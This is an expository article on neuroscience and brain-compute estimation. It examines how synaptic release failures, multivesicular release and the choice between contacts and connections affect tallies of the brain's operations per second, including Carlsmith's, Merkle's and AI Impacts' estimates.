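# Counting synaptic operations in the brain when most spikes release no transmitter

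## How a synapse transmits and how brain operations are tallied

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, which signal to one another mainly at synapses, the junctions where one cell's output fibre (its axon) nearly touches another cell. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along the axon and its branches to the synapses the cell makes. To compare a brain with a computer, people often estimate how many synapses there are and how often a spike reaches each one, then multiply the two and treat the product as the brain's rate of operations.

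When a spike reaches a synapse, the synapse often releases no chemical transmitter, and the receiving cell gets no signal. Körber and Kuner (2016), in *Molecular Machines Regulating the Release Probability of Synaptic Vesicles*, put the share of spikes that cause a release at only about 15% for a typical forebrain synapse, while *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* puts it at about half for most synapses. Counting arriving spikes therefore gives a different total from counting releases in the same brain. Authors use "synaptic operation" for either event, and sometimes for other things, so a total means little unless its author defines the term.

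### From spike to voltage change

The transmitting side of a synapse stores its transmitter in vesicles, membrane bags a few tens of nanometres across. A few vesicles sit against the cell membrane at the active zone, the patch that faces the receiving cell. An arriving spike changes the voltage across that membrane, which opens calcium channels. Calcium rushes in because it is far more concentrated outside the cell than inside. It binds to a sensor protein on the vesicles, and proteins called SNAREs then pull a vesicle and the cell membrane together until they merge and the vesicle's contents spill into the gap between the cells. This fusion of one vesicle, with the delivery of its contents, is called a release, and it takes less than a millisecond from the trigger.

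The transmitter diffuses across the gap and binds to receptors on the receiving neuron. At the synapses relevant here, these receptors are ion channels, which open and let a small current flow. The current raises the neuron's voltage at an excitatory synapse and lowers it at an inhibitory one. The neuron combines these changes from its thousands of synapses and fires its own spike if the voltage rises high enough.

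Most of these steps follow fairly reliably from the one before, but vesicle fusion does not. Before a vesicle can fuse, its SNARE proteins have to change shape, which requires crossing an energy barrier. Wang, Dudko and Behrens (2021), in *A theory of synaptic transmission*, treat this change as a thermal escape, in which random molecular motion occasionally carries the proteins over the barrier. Calcium lowers the barrier and makes crossing much more likely, but the calcium signal is brief, so whether the proteins cross in time is a matter of chance.

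If two SNARE assemblies must both change shape during a spike lasting time T, and each does so at rate r, their formula gives the chance that the vesicle fuses as (1 − e^(−rT))². With T at one millisecond and r at an illustrative 0.5 per millisecond, the chance is about 15%. Doubling r raises it to 40%. Since r climbs steeply with calcium, a modest difference in calcium entry can make an unreliable synapse fairly reliable.

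Release also depends on chance before the spike arrives. A vesicle can fuse only if it is already in place and primed, meaning that its fusion machinery is assembled, and priming is reversible. In *Selective, genetically induced increase in synaptic vesicle priming*, Aldahabi, Balint and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate the chance of release by multiplying the probability that a primed vesicle occupies the release site by the probability that a primed vesicle fuses when the spike arrives. If a primed vesicle is there half the time and would fuse 40% of the time, the overall chance is 20%.

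A spike that reaches a synapse without releasing a vesicle is called a failure. Failures can occur even when the spike and the synapse are working normally. The spike travels the length of the axon, the channels open and calcium enters, but by chance no vesicle fuses.

### The quantal model

Neuroscientists describe synaptic transmission with a model that goes back to a 1954 paper by José del Castillo and Bernard Katz. *Identifiability of a Binomial Synapse* recounts how they noticed that the receiving cell's responses were all multiples of one small unit and concluded that transmitter comes in packets. Each packet, or quantum, is the content of one vesicle.

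The model needs only three quantities: the number of release sites (places where a single vesicle can fuse), the probability that a given site releases its vesicle when a spike arrives, and the size of the response to one vesicle, usually written q. The mean response is the product of the three (Brachtendorf, Bornschein and Schmidt, 2025, *Estimates of quantal synaptic parameters*). If the sites act independently and all have the same probability, the number of vesicles released per spike follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in several tosses of a biased coin.

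"Synapse" can mean either a contact or a connection. A contact is one physical synapse as seen in an electron microscope, usually with a single active zone. A connection is all the contacts that one neuron makes onto another. The two counts can differ a good deal. *Estimating the Readily-Releasable Vesicle Pool Size at Synaptic Connections in the Neocortex* (Barros-Zulaica, Rahmon and colleagues, 2019) uses a model of rat cortex in which 37 million contacts make up 8 million connections, an average of between four and five contacts per connection. Whole-brain synapse counts are counts of contacts.

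| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n | release sites at one contact | 5 |
| v | vesicle release probability: the chance that one site releases its vesicle on a spike arrival | 0.1 |
| P | release probability: the chance that the contact releases at least one vesicle on a spike arrival | 1 − (1 − v)^n = 0.41 |
| m | releases per arrival: the mean number of vesicles the contact releases per spike arrival | n × v = 0.5 |
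| k | contacts in one connection | 1 (a single contact) |

The formula for P comes from working out the failures first. Each site stays silent with probability 1 − v, here 0.9, and a failure requires all five to stay silent at once, which has probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The contact releases something in the remaining 41% of cases. (For a connection failure, every one of the k contacts has to fail on the same spike.)

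If a thousand spikes reach this contact, on average about 590 release nothing, 328 release one vesicle, 73 release two, and 8 or 9 release three or more. About 410 spikes therefore succeed, and together they release 500 vesicles. The 90 extra vesicles account for the difference between P and m. They come from multivesicular release, the release of more than one vesicle at a single contact after one spike. At a contact with only one release site, v, P and m are equal. With many sites or a high v, m can exceed 1, but P cannot.

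Researchers long usually assumed that a contact in the cortex releases at most one vesicle per spike, but this now looks doubtful as a general rule. Barros-Zulaica and colleagues found that the assumption made their simulated connections between large pyramidal cells vary more from trial to trial than real recordings do, and that two to three release sites per contact fitted better. More directly, *Dynamic nanoscale architecture of synaptic vesicle fusion in mouse hippocampal neurons* reports electron-microscope images of 39 stimulated synapses with fusion under way, and 9 of those synapses showed more than one fusion event. Counting one vesicle per successful transmission is therefore a simplification, though a tolerable one on those numbers.

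The binomial part of the model also has some direct support. Aldahabi and colleagues recorded from connected pairs of neurons in slices of mouse hippocampus. They made one cell fire and measured the current in the other. The number of vesicles released from trial to trial matched a binomial distribution within the statistical error. In mice with a mutation in Munc13-1, a protein that primes vesicles, v was 0.62, compared with 0.30 in normal mice, and the mean current was roughly double, at 184 picoamperes compared with 93. The number of release sites (10 or 11 for the whole connection) and the current per vesicle barely differed. This shows that v can change on its own, and that a neuron can fail less often without growing new synapses.

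In real synapses, release probability varies widely, even between synapses on the same axon. It also changes over milliseconds to seconds depending on the synapse's recent spikes, an effect called short-term plasticity. P for the tenth spike in a burst may therefore be well above or below P for the first. The number of release sites is also hard to measure, and Brachtendorf and colleagues point out that two standard methods disagree about the same synapses. For connections between large pyramidal cells in the cortex, one method drives the synapse with a rapid train of spikes until its ready vesicles run low, and gives a pool of 20 to 28 vesicles. The other uses trial-to-trial variance and gives about 8 sites. The group's simulations suggest that the first number is higher because that method can also count vesicles waiting behind the release sites. Here n counts all release sites, occupied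 or not, and v includes the chance that a site is empty.

In the literature, "release probability" sometimes means v and sometimes P, and Körber and Kuner use it for both single vesicles and whole synapses. In the example above, a reader who mistook v for P would conclude that the contact succeeds on 10% of spikes, when it succeeds on 41%.

### The standard tally

The usual estimate of synaptic computation has three factors:

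synapses × mean firing rate × FLOP per event = FLOP per second

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication on a computer. The first two factors together give the number of spike arrivals per second, because a spike in a neuron goes out to all of that neuron's contacts. (Strictly, this works only if neurons with many outgoing contacts fire at about the same average rate as neurons with few. At order-of-magnitude precision hardly anyone worries about that.)

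The most thorough treatment is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith takes 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in the whole brain. He uses a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, a lower range than many earlier authors used, largely because of how much energy spikes use. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second.

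Carlsmith then counts one FLOP per event. A spike at a synapse raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by some amount, the synapse's weight, and he reasons that a computer can do the same by adding that weight to a running total. Artificial neural networks also multiply the weight by the signal, but that step is unnecessary here because a spike is either present or absent, so the multiplication would only ever be by 1 or 0. He guesses that 8-bit precision is enough for the addition. The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

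That figure covers synaptic transmission only. Carlsmith's range for the whole brain, which also includes determining when a neuron fires and learning, runs up to 10¹⁷. The assumption of one FLOP per spike is also open to dispute. He cites an estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar that allows 40 FLOP per spike just for the rise and decay of the current at a synapse.

Carlsmith reviews tallies of this kind going back to the 1980s. They range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second, in units that do not always match, and he finds that most of the spread comes from different guesses about synapse number and firing rate. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) expresses the world's computing capacity in brains, using 10¹⁶ FLOP per second as the capacity of one brain, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. He explains that the low end comes from counting only the spikes that cross synapses.

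No one is close to replacing the estimated number of synapses with an actual count. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), the largest piece of human brain mapped finely enough to show individual synapses was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

The formula multiplies the number of synapses by the firing rate and doesn't include release probability. It therefore counts every spike that arrives at a synapse, whether or not the synapse releases transmitter. Suppose we count releases instead, and assume that the release probability P is between 0.1 and 0.5 and that each success releases exactly one vesicle. A thousand arrivals then yield 100 to 500 releases, so the count is 2 to 10 times smaller. This leaves open whether a tally of the brain's operations should count arrivals or releases.

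The number of synapses and the firing rate are each uncertain by a factor of ten, so the standard tally is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. Counting releases instead of arrivals changes the tally by at most about a factor of ten. Better measurements of the brain would not fully settle which to use, because the choice is partly a decision about what to count.

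## Choosing which event to count

Most published estimates of the brain's synaptic operations count arriving spikes, and few mention that many of those spikes release no transmitter. The wording can hide this. Carlsmith counts the spikes that arrive at an average synapse each second, although he calls his unit a "spike through synapse", which sounds like a signal that gets across. He allots the same amount of computation to every arrival, whether or not it releases transmitter. He discusses release failures as a form of randomness and guesses that modelling them would take little extra computation, but he doesn't change the number of events to account for them.

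### What published tallies count

Merkle (1989) used this method in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, multiplying 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second. He also made an estimate from energy use. By his calculation, moving an impulse one millimetre along an axon takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so a brain using 10 watts for this could move its impulses a combined 2 × 10¹⁵ millimetres per second. He guessed that an impulse passes about one synapse per millimetre, which gives 2 × 10¹⁵ synapse operations per second. Both estimates count impulses arriving at synapses. The energy estimate could hardly count releases instead, because the axon uses that energy before the synapse either releases transmitter or fails to.

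The endnotes that Open Philanthropy published with Carlsmith's report quote about a dozen later estimates. The chip designer Carver Mead wrote in 1990 that a nerve pulse "arrives" at each synapse about ten times a second, so he was counting arrivals. (His figures multiply to 10¹⁷, though he gave the total as 10¹⁶.) Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that signals are "transmitted along" synapses about 100 times a second. That could mean releases, but his calculation doesn't account for spikes that release no transmitter.

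Rahul Sarpeshkar came closest to stating the assumption. In 1997 he multiplied the number of synapses in the cortex by 7.5 spikes per second and got 3.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, "assuming that each synapse is always operational and constantly computing". He may only have meant that no synapse is dormant, but the phrase shows that the total describes a brain whose synapses all work all the time. His 2010 estimate counts 50 FLOP for every spike at every synapse, including 40 for the current in the receiving cell. That current flows only after a release, so when a spike releases no transmitter, 40 of the 50 FLOP represent something that didn't happen.

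Ray Kurzweil's 2005 figure of about 10¹⁶ "synaptic transactions" per second is an upper limit on what synapses could do, not a count of spikes. He took 10¹⁴ connections and assumed that each needs five milliseconds to reset, which lets it act at most 200 times a second. At Carlsmith's firing rates of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, spikes arrive at least 200 times less often than that, so correcting Kurzweil's figure for release failures would matter less than correcting its rate.

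Martins, Angelica and colleagues (2019), in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, repeat estimates from a 2012 study with the same lead author. In those estimates, the brain has 2.42 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which together process 4.31 × 10¹⁵ spikes and 5.52 × 10¹⁶ bits per second. These figures imply about 18 spikes per synapse per second and about 13 bits per spike. Martins and colleagues mention no allowance for release failures alongside these numbers. If the 18 included only spikes that release transmitter, spikes would have to arrive even more often, and 18 per second is already far above the rates Carlsmith considers likely.

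Another estimate uses a supercomputer benchmark, traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a machine can follow the links in a very large network. *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the timing of advanced AI, treats neurons as the points of a network and synapses as its links, and estimates how many links transmit signals each second. Taken literally, that means counting releases. The paper instead multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, which gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. It discusses several of its assumptions at length, but not the assumption that every spike releases transmitter at every synapse it reaches.

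The choice of event affects how computers compare with the brain. The fastest machine on the test at the time managed 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, about one twenty-eighth of the top of the range estimated for the brain. If only one in ten spikes arriving at a synapse causes a release, and only releases count as traversals, the top of the range falls to 6.4 × 10¹³ TEPS, less than three times the machine's score.

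People who simulate brains on computers also count arrivals, because each arriving spike requires computation. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports simulations of networks of 1.5 billion neurons, with the number of input synapses per neuron raised from 100 to 1,000. Each neuron then received more spikes, and the machine needed more floating-point operations to compute their weighted sum.

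Engineers also quote energy per "synaptic event". *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* gives just under 6 microjoules per event for a model of a small patch of cortex, both on SpiNNaker, a computer designed for simulating spiking neurons, and on a conventional computing cluster. Such an event is normally the arrival of a spike at a synapse, because modellers almost never include random release, as the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith. In real cortex, perhaps three arrivals in four fail, so a machine that uses 6 microjoules per arrival would use about 24 for each arrival that would succeed in cortex.

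Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, do correct for failures. They divide the cortex's energy budget between computation and communication, which requires knowing how many synaptic transmissions it takes to fire a neuron. They calculate a neuron's effective inputs by multiplying its number of synapses by the share of arriving spikes that release transmitter. Their two predictions for the number of transmissions needed to fire a neuron are 2,500 and 2,000.

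Multiplying a neuron's synapses by their success rate gives the number of transmissions behind one of its spikes if the neuron fires at the same average rate as the neurons that feed it. Each contact then receives, on average, one spike for every spike the neuron fires. A neuron with 8,000 contacts (a number chosen for illustration) receives 8,000 spikes for each one it fires, and the standard tally would count these as 8,000 operations. If a quarter of them trigger transmitter release, only 2,000 affect the neuron's voltage, and a tally of effective inputs would count only those.

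| Tally | Event counted | Total | Correction for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | impulse at a synapse | 10¹⁶ per second | none |
| Mead, 1990 | pulse arriving at a synapse | 10¹⁶ per second, as stated | none |
| Sarpeshkar, 1997 | spike at a synapse in the cortex | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ per second | none; assumes synapses always operate |
| Bostrom, 1998 | signal along a synapse | 5 × 10¹⁶ per second, at 5 bits each | none |
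| Kurzweil, 2005 | five-millisecond slot in which a synapse could act | 10¹⁶ per second | none |
| 2012 study repeated by Martins and colleagues | spike processed at a synapse | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ per second | none given with the figures |
| AI Impacts, 2015 | link traversed | 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ per second | none |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | spike arriving at a synapse | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ per second | none |
| Levy and Calvert, 2021 | successful transmission | 2,000 to 2,500 per output spike of one neuron | multiplies by the success rate |

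### Arguments for counting arrivals

That most people count arrivals doesn't make it right. It is also the easier count, because it needs no value for release probability. And nobody can settle the matter just by looking at a brain, since a brain has no labelled operations. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) notes that it isn't yet clear whether the cell, the synapse or the single transmitter receptor is the scale relevant to computation. At the scale of receptors, a failure involves no operations, because no transmitter reaches them. At the scale of whole cells, only a cell's own spikes count, and individual arrivals drop out of the tally. The problem of failures arises because nearly everyone takes the synapse as the unit. (Whether that should mean a contact, a whole connection or a single vesicle is a further choice.)

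One reason to count a failure is that the synapse still went through the steps that lead up to a release. Similarly, a computer that tests whether a number is above 10 has carried out the test even if the answer is no.

A failure can also change what the contact does next. If a contact has one release site with a vesicle ready to fuse, a spike that releases the vesicle leaves the site empty, and a second spike ten milliseconds later will probably fail. If the first spike fails, the vesicle is still there, and calcium left over from that spike can make the second more likely to succeed. A contact that has just failed therefore differs both from one that has just released and from one that received no spike, so a simulation that includes short-term plasticity has to account for failures. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues built their 2009 simulator of the cortex along these lines. It updates the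 state of a synapse whenever a spike reaches it, according to the passage that Open Philanthropy quotes.

Counting every arriving spike is also the more cautious choice. Carlsmith wants to know how much computing power is enough to do what the brain does, and for that purpose an overcount does little harm. Apart from the occasional vesicle that fuses without a spike, a contact can't release transmitter more often than spikes arrive, so a computer that can perform one operation per arrival can also perform one per release.

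Counting every arrival is cautious only about the number of events, and the estimate can still be too low if it assigns too few FLOP to each one. Suppose that a quarter of arrivals release transmitter and that Sarpeshkar is right that reproducing the resulting current takes 40 FLOP. A thousand arrivals then require 10,000 FLOP, ten times the total at one FLOP per arrival. Carlsmith guards against this separately by using 100 FLOP per arrival at the high end.

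### Arguments for counting releases

The main argument for counting only spikes that release transmitter follows from Carlsmith's reason for assigning one FLOP. He assigns it because the computer has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage. When a spike releases no transmitter, the voltage doesn't change, so there is nothing to add. If the FLOP represents that addition, only spikes that release transmitter should count as one.

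Carlsmith also has a general rule that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it affects the signals the cell sends to other cells. By that rule, a failure doesn't matter when it happens, because its immediate effect on the receiving cell is the same as if no spike had come. It can matter later by affecting the contact's next release, but a count of releases would already include that effect.

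A remark by the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith, in interview notes quoted by Open Philanthropy, also supports the lower count. Eliasmith builds large models of the brain and found that nearly everything in them works with random synapses, but that the models then need more synapses. If the same is true of real brains, some of their synapses compensate for unreliability. A computer with reliable synapses could leave those out, so counting every spike arrival at every biological synapse would overstate the number of operations it needs. This is one modeller's experience, and it doesn't establish how many synapses a computer could leave out.

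### Whether a failure is like silence

The standard count already leaves out synapses that are not receiving a spike. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, only one synapse in 1,000 to 10,000 receives a spike in any given millisecond. Carlsmith counts no operations for the others, which he calls the "sparse FLOPs assumption". The total is much higher without this assumption. A program that updates 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond makes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, and some experts do estimate the brain's computation this way. Counting releases instead of arrivals would not change that total, because the program updates every synapse whether or not a spike has arrived.

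The assumption that an idle synapse performs no operations might seem to extend to a synapse that receives a spike but releases no transmitter, since neither changes the receiving cell's voltage.

A program can skip idle contacts more easily than contacts that fail to release transmitter. When a neuron fires, the program looks up the list of contacts that the spike will reach. An idle contact isn't on the list for any neuron that is firing, so the program does no work on it. A contact that is about to fail is on the list, and nothing yet distinguishes it from those that will succeed. In a brain, random molecular motion determines which contacts release transmitter. A computer has to do at least some work to determine this, unless its hardware is random too.

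Artificial neural networks offer a close parallel. Many of the numbers inside them are zeros, and multiplying by zero is wasted effort. Carlsmith cites the chip company Cerebras, whose processor detects zeros and skips the multiplication. Cerebras names dropout as one source of the zeros. This training technique switches off randomly chosen units in the network, much as a synapse fails at random. The chip skips the multiplications that would have followed, but the computer has already done the work of choosing which units to switch off.

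A program could avoid deciding whether each arrival succeeds by using averages. Suppose a contact succeeds on a quarter of arrivals and adds 4 units of voltage when it does. Over 1,000 arrivals, a program that copies the randomness makes 1,000 random draws and about 250 additions of 4. A program that ignores the randomness adds the average, 1 unit, on every arrival, which takes 1,000 additions and no draws. Both add about 1,000 units in total. Both programs also need at least one step per arrival, including arrivals that fail, so the work grows with the number of arrivals.

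That isn't a strict rule, however. If all the contacts on an axon had the same release probability, a program could draw a random number to determine how many contacts to skip before the next success. At a release probability of one quarter, it would need only about 250 draws per 1,000 arrivals and would never process the failures individually. Real contacts make this harder because their release probabilities differ even along one axon and change with recent spikes. A failure might still require almost no computation, but someone has to show how, whereas an idle synapse requires none because the program never processes it. The sparse FLOPs assumption alone therefore doesn't justify leaving failures out of the count.

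### Matching the count to the question

Carlsmith compares the search for the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. The question has no answer until someone explains what they want to know. Likewise, whether to count spike arrivals or transmitter releases depends on what the count is for.

Counting the spikes that arrive at synapses is the sensible default for estimating how much computing is enough to do the brain's tasks. The count may be several times too high, but overcounting doesn't undermine a claim that a machine is powerful enough, as long as the estimate allows enough computation per event.

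For an argument that a machine is not powerful enough, the cautious choice is instead the smaller number, because an overcount makes the brain look harder to match than it is. AI Impacts describes its TEPS figure as, on one interpretation, a lower bound on the communication a computer would need to simulate the brain's connections and firing. An arrival count like this is too high to serve as a lower bound, because the computer could decide which contacts fail before it sends any messages. It could then send messages only to the contacts that succeed, so it would traverse only as many links as there are successes.

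A faithful simulation is more demanding than doing the same tasks, because it has to reproduce what happens inside each contact. The count must therefore include every spike that arrives at a contact, since even those that release no transmitter change its state. Counting arrivals may still miss some of the work, because leftover calcium drains away and empty release sites refill between spikes. A simulator has to either update these continuously or calculate at the next spike how much they have changed.

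An estimate of the brain's energy use needs to count both spikes and releases, with a separate energy figure for each. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* draws on earlier findings that synaptic transmission uses the largest share of the brain's signalling energy, mostly to pump ions back out after they have flowed through the receiving cell's membrane. Those ions flow only after a release, so the researchers measure energy in their model by the expected strength of a synapse, which falls as failures become more common. But the energy Merkle counts, for moving the impulse along the axon, is the same whether or not the spike causes a release.

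Releases are a better guide than arrivals to how much information one neuron passes to the next, because a spike that releases no transmitter delivers nothing the receiving cell could use. If most spikes fail, Bostrom's 5 bits per signal can't all reach the next cell, and neither can the 13 or so implied by the 2012 study. The number of bits doesn't rise in proportion to the transmission, though. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes earlier experiments by the same group on the synapse that relays signals from the eye to the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain. Larger currents there would have passed on more information in total, but less for each unit of energy.

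## Choosing the physical unit: connection, contact or vesicle

A spike that travels from one neuron to another can count as one event or as several. It crosses one connection, but it arrives at every contact in that connection, and each contact may release one vesicle, several or none. A count must therefore specify its physical unit as well as whether it covers arrivals or releases.

In a connection with five contacts (k = 5), each with one release site and a release probability (P) of 0.5, one spike produces five arrivals and an average of 2.5 releases. The connection fails, meaning that no contact releases, on about 3% of spikes (0.5⁵). If P is 0.25, the average falls to 1.25 releases and the connection fails on 24% of spikes (0.75⁵).

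| For one spike | P = 0.5 | P = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Connections crossed | 1 | 1 |
| Spike arrivals at contacts | 5 | 5 |
| Releases, on average | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Chance that the whole connection fails | 3% | 24% |

The connection with P = 0.5 would look almost perfectly reliable in a recording from the receiving cell, although half of its contacts fail on a typical spike. With enough contacts, at least a few release transmitter on nearly every spike, even if each one is unreliable. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Unveiling the Synaptic Function and Structure Using Paired Recordings*, say this is why experiments on slices of cortex generally report few failures.

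### Weights, contacts and whole-brain totals

Microscopists count contacts, but an artificial neural network has one weight for each pair of linked units, and the connection is arguably the closest equivalent in a brain. All the contacts in a connection receive the same spikes, so a program that ignored the randomness of transmitter release could add up their average effects in advance and store the sum as a single weight. For a connection with five contacts, it would then perform one addition per spike instead of five.

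That works best if the contacts affect the receiving cell in much the same way. In *Quantal Analysis Reveals a Functional Correlation between Presynaptic and Postsynaptic Efficacy*, Hardingham, Read and colleagues studied pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, in layers 2 and 3 of rat cortex. Most contacts between these cells lay close to the receiving cell's body, and a computer model of such a cell suggested that equal currents there produce similar voltages at the cell body. The case for a single weight is weaker where contacts lie far apart on the cell's branches or where the branches combine signals in complicated ways. A program that reproduced the randomness would also need more than a fixed weight, since five contacts with one site each can deliver anything from zero to five vesicles. It could still draw that number once per spike if all the contacts had the same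 P.

Counting connections lowers the total by a factor of k, the number of contacts per connection. In the model of rat cortex that Barros-Zulaica and colleagues used, k is about 4.6. Dividing Carlsmith's 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second by 4.6 gives roughly 2 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁴ connection events per second. Counting releases would lower the total by about as much if P were 0.2 and each success released one vesicle.

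Making both reductions by dividing by k and then multiplying by P undercounts successful connection events. A thousand arrivals at five-contact connections amount to 200 connection events. With P at 0.25 per contact, about 76% of those events release at least one vesicle, so about 150 succeed. Multiplying 200 by P gives only 50, a third of the correct count.

The value of k for a whole brain is also uncertain. The figure of 4.6 comes from a model of 31,000 neurons in 0.29 cubic millimetres of tissue, so it describes only connections between near neighbours. Hardingham and colleagues traced 13 pairs of rat cells and found one to four contacts per connection, with an average of 2.6. Other researchers have reported four to eight in layer 5. Some connections elsewhere have very few contacts, such as those from granule cells to Purkinje cells in the cerebellum. Dividing a whole-brain total by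 4.6 treats every connection as a local one in the cortex.

### One vesicle or several per contact

The older view that a contact releases at most one vesicle came from plots of how often a synapse produced responses of each size. These plots sometimes showed separate peaks, spaced by the size of the response to one vesicle. As Qi and colleagues recount, the number of peaks at some synapses matched the number of contacts visible under the microscope. Researchers inferred that each contact released one vesicle or none. Most synapses show no clear peaks, however, so the hypothesis rested on the minority whose responses were easiest to interpret.

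Recordings by Hardingham and colleagues support the idea that each contact has one release site, at least for one kind of connection. They recorded 137 connected pairs of pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 of rat visual cortex and could fit a simple binomial model to 50 of them, which gave an average of 3.1 release sites per connection. For nine pairs they had both an estimate of release sites and a count of apparent contacts, and the two numbers were identical in five.

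There is a reason to be cautious about this agreement. Fitting the model requires distinct peaks, and peaks tend to blur when a connection has many release sites. The method may therefore have discarded connections whose contacts had several sites each. (The fitted connections did resemble the others in average response and failure rate, which is some reassurance.)

Silver and colleagues (2003) provide better evidence for the one-vesicle view. They studied connections from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3 in the part of rat cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. The release probability was about 0.8, yet they found only one vesicle released per contact. If each contact had several release sites with that probability, it would have released more than one vesicle on most spikes.

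Results differ in layer 5, where Loebel, Silberberg and colleagues (2009) recorded 20 connections between large pyramidal cells in young rats for *Multiquantal Release Underlies the Distribution of Synaptic Efficacies in the Neocortex*. They made one cell fire eight spikes at 20 per second, then a ninth about half a second later, and repeated the sequence 30 to 45 times. The responses shrank during the train as release sites emptied. The researchers calculated the release probability from the rate of shrinking, then used the variation between repeats to calculate the number of sites. Connections averaged 53 sites, with a range of 7 to 170, although such connections have only four to eight contacts.

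An average of 53 seems very high, and it depends on the model being right. Loebel and colleagues therefore made another estimate that used only whether each spike produced a response. They set the threshold so high that they counted some real responses as failures, which lowers the estimated number of sites. The average lower bound was still about 21 sites for the 15 connections where this method worked. Even spread over eight contacts, that is more than two sites each. Three other connections never failed in about 400 responses each.

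Barros-Zulaica and colleagues found two to three sites per contact in 33 pairs of the same kind. That is far fewer sites per contact than Loebel's average implies, but still more than one.

Methods probably account for some of the disagreement. *Quantifying Repetitive Transmission at Chemical Synapses* lists published estimates of the number of release sites in connections between layer 5 cells, which average 3.4 in rat visual cortex, 53 in the touch area of rat cortex, and 15 in the front of the ferret's cortex. Hardingham and colleagues got the figure of 3.4 by fitting only seven connections with their peak-based method. Animals and brain areas differ, but a sixteenfold gap between two areas of rat cortex seems too large to be purely biological.

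Holler and colleagues (2021) recorded from connected pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex and identified the synapses between them. They found that these synapses too can release several vesicles on a single spike, which is called multivesicular release, as Jones (2021) reports in *Flexible Synapse Strength May Underpin Mammal Brain's Complexity*. They also confirmed that larger synapses are stronger, according to The Scientist.

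The most relevant experiment for a tally of the human brain compared human and rat tissue directly. In *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release*, Molnár, Rózsa and colleagues used healthy human cortex that surgeons had to remove to reach deep brain tumours. They recorded 39 human and 26 rat connections in which a pyramidal cell excites a fast-spiking interneuron, an inhibitory cell that fires rapid trains of spikes. They estimated the number of release sites in 10 human and 12 rat connections.

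To do this, they varied the calcium in the fluid around the slice, which changes v, and measured the average response and its variance. The number of vesicles released varies little from trial to trial when release is very rare or nearly certain, and varies most in between. The curve of variance against average response therefore gives both the number of sites and the response to one vesicle.

Human connections had 20.5 release sites on average and rat connections had 4.7. The number of contacts was nearly the same, at 3.3 and 2.9, so the difference came from the number of release sites per contact, which was about 6.2 in humans and 1.6 in rats. Electron microscopy supported this, showing that human active zones were about twice as large as those in rats and held 4.2 vesicles against the membrane, compared with 1.3.

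The ratio of 6.2 is less certain than the vesicle counts. Molnár and colleagues divided one average by another, and the two averages came from sets of cells that only partly overlapped. Only four human connections had both measurements, and they averaged 5.7 sites per contact with a very wide spread. The ratio agrees with the electron microscopy, though, so the typical human contact of this kind probably has several sites.

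Contacts with several release sites also occur in mice. Karlocai, Heredi and colleagues (2021) studied the same kind of connection, from pyramidal cells to fast-spiking interneurons, in the mouse hippocampus (*Variability in the Munc13-1 content of excitatory release sites*). In 26 pairs, they found an average of 4.9 sites per active zone, with a range of 1 to 17. A single type of connection can therefore include both one-vesicle and many-vesicle contacts.

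| Connection | Release sites per contact | Connections behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rat visual cortex, layers 2 and 3, between pyramidal cells | about 1 | 9 |
| Rat touch cortex, layer 5, between pyramidal cells | 2 to 3; an earlier estimate implies 7 to 13 | 33; 20 |
| Rat cortex, pyramidal cell to interneuron | 1.6 | 12 |
| Human cortex, pyramidal cell to interneuron | 6.2 | 10 |
| Mouse hippocampus, pyramidal cell to interneuron | 4.9 | 26 |

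Qi and colleagues also cite evidence that, in mice, connections between excitatory cells in layer 4 release one vesicle per contact in the visual cortex but several in the touch cortex. They conclude that the number depends on the type of synapse, the cortical area and the species. That seems right, so we can't apply a value of n from one rat experiment to the whole human brain with much confidence.

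### When releases outnumber arrivals

If a contact has several release sites, counting releases can raise the total instead of lowering it. Suppose a contact has five sites (n = 5) and each releases with probability 0.4 (v = 0.4). The contact fails with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so P is 0.92. The average number of releases per arrival, m, is 5 × 0.4 = 2. A thousand arrivals therefore produce about 78 failures and 2,000 releases.

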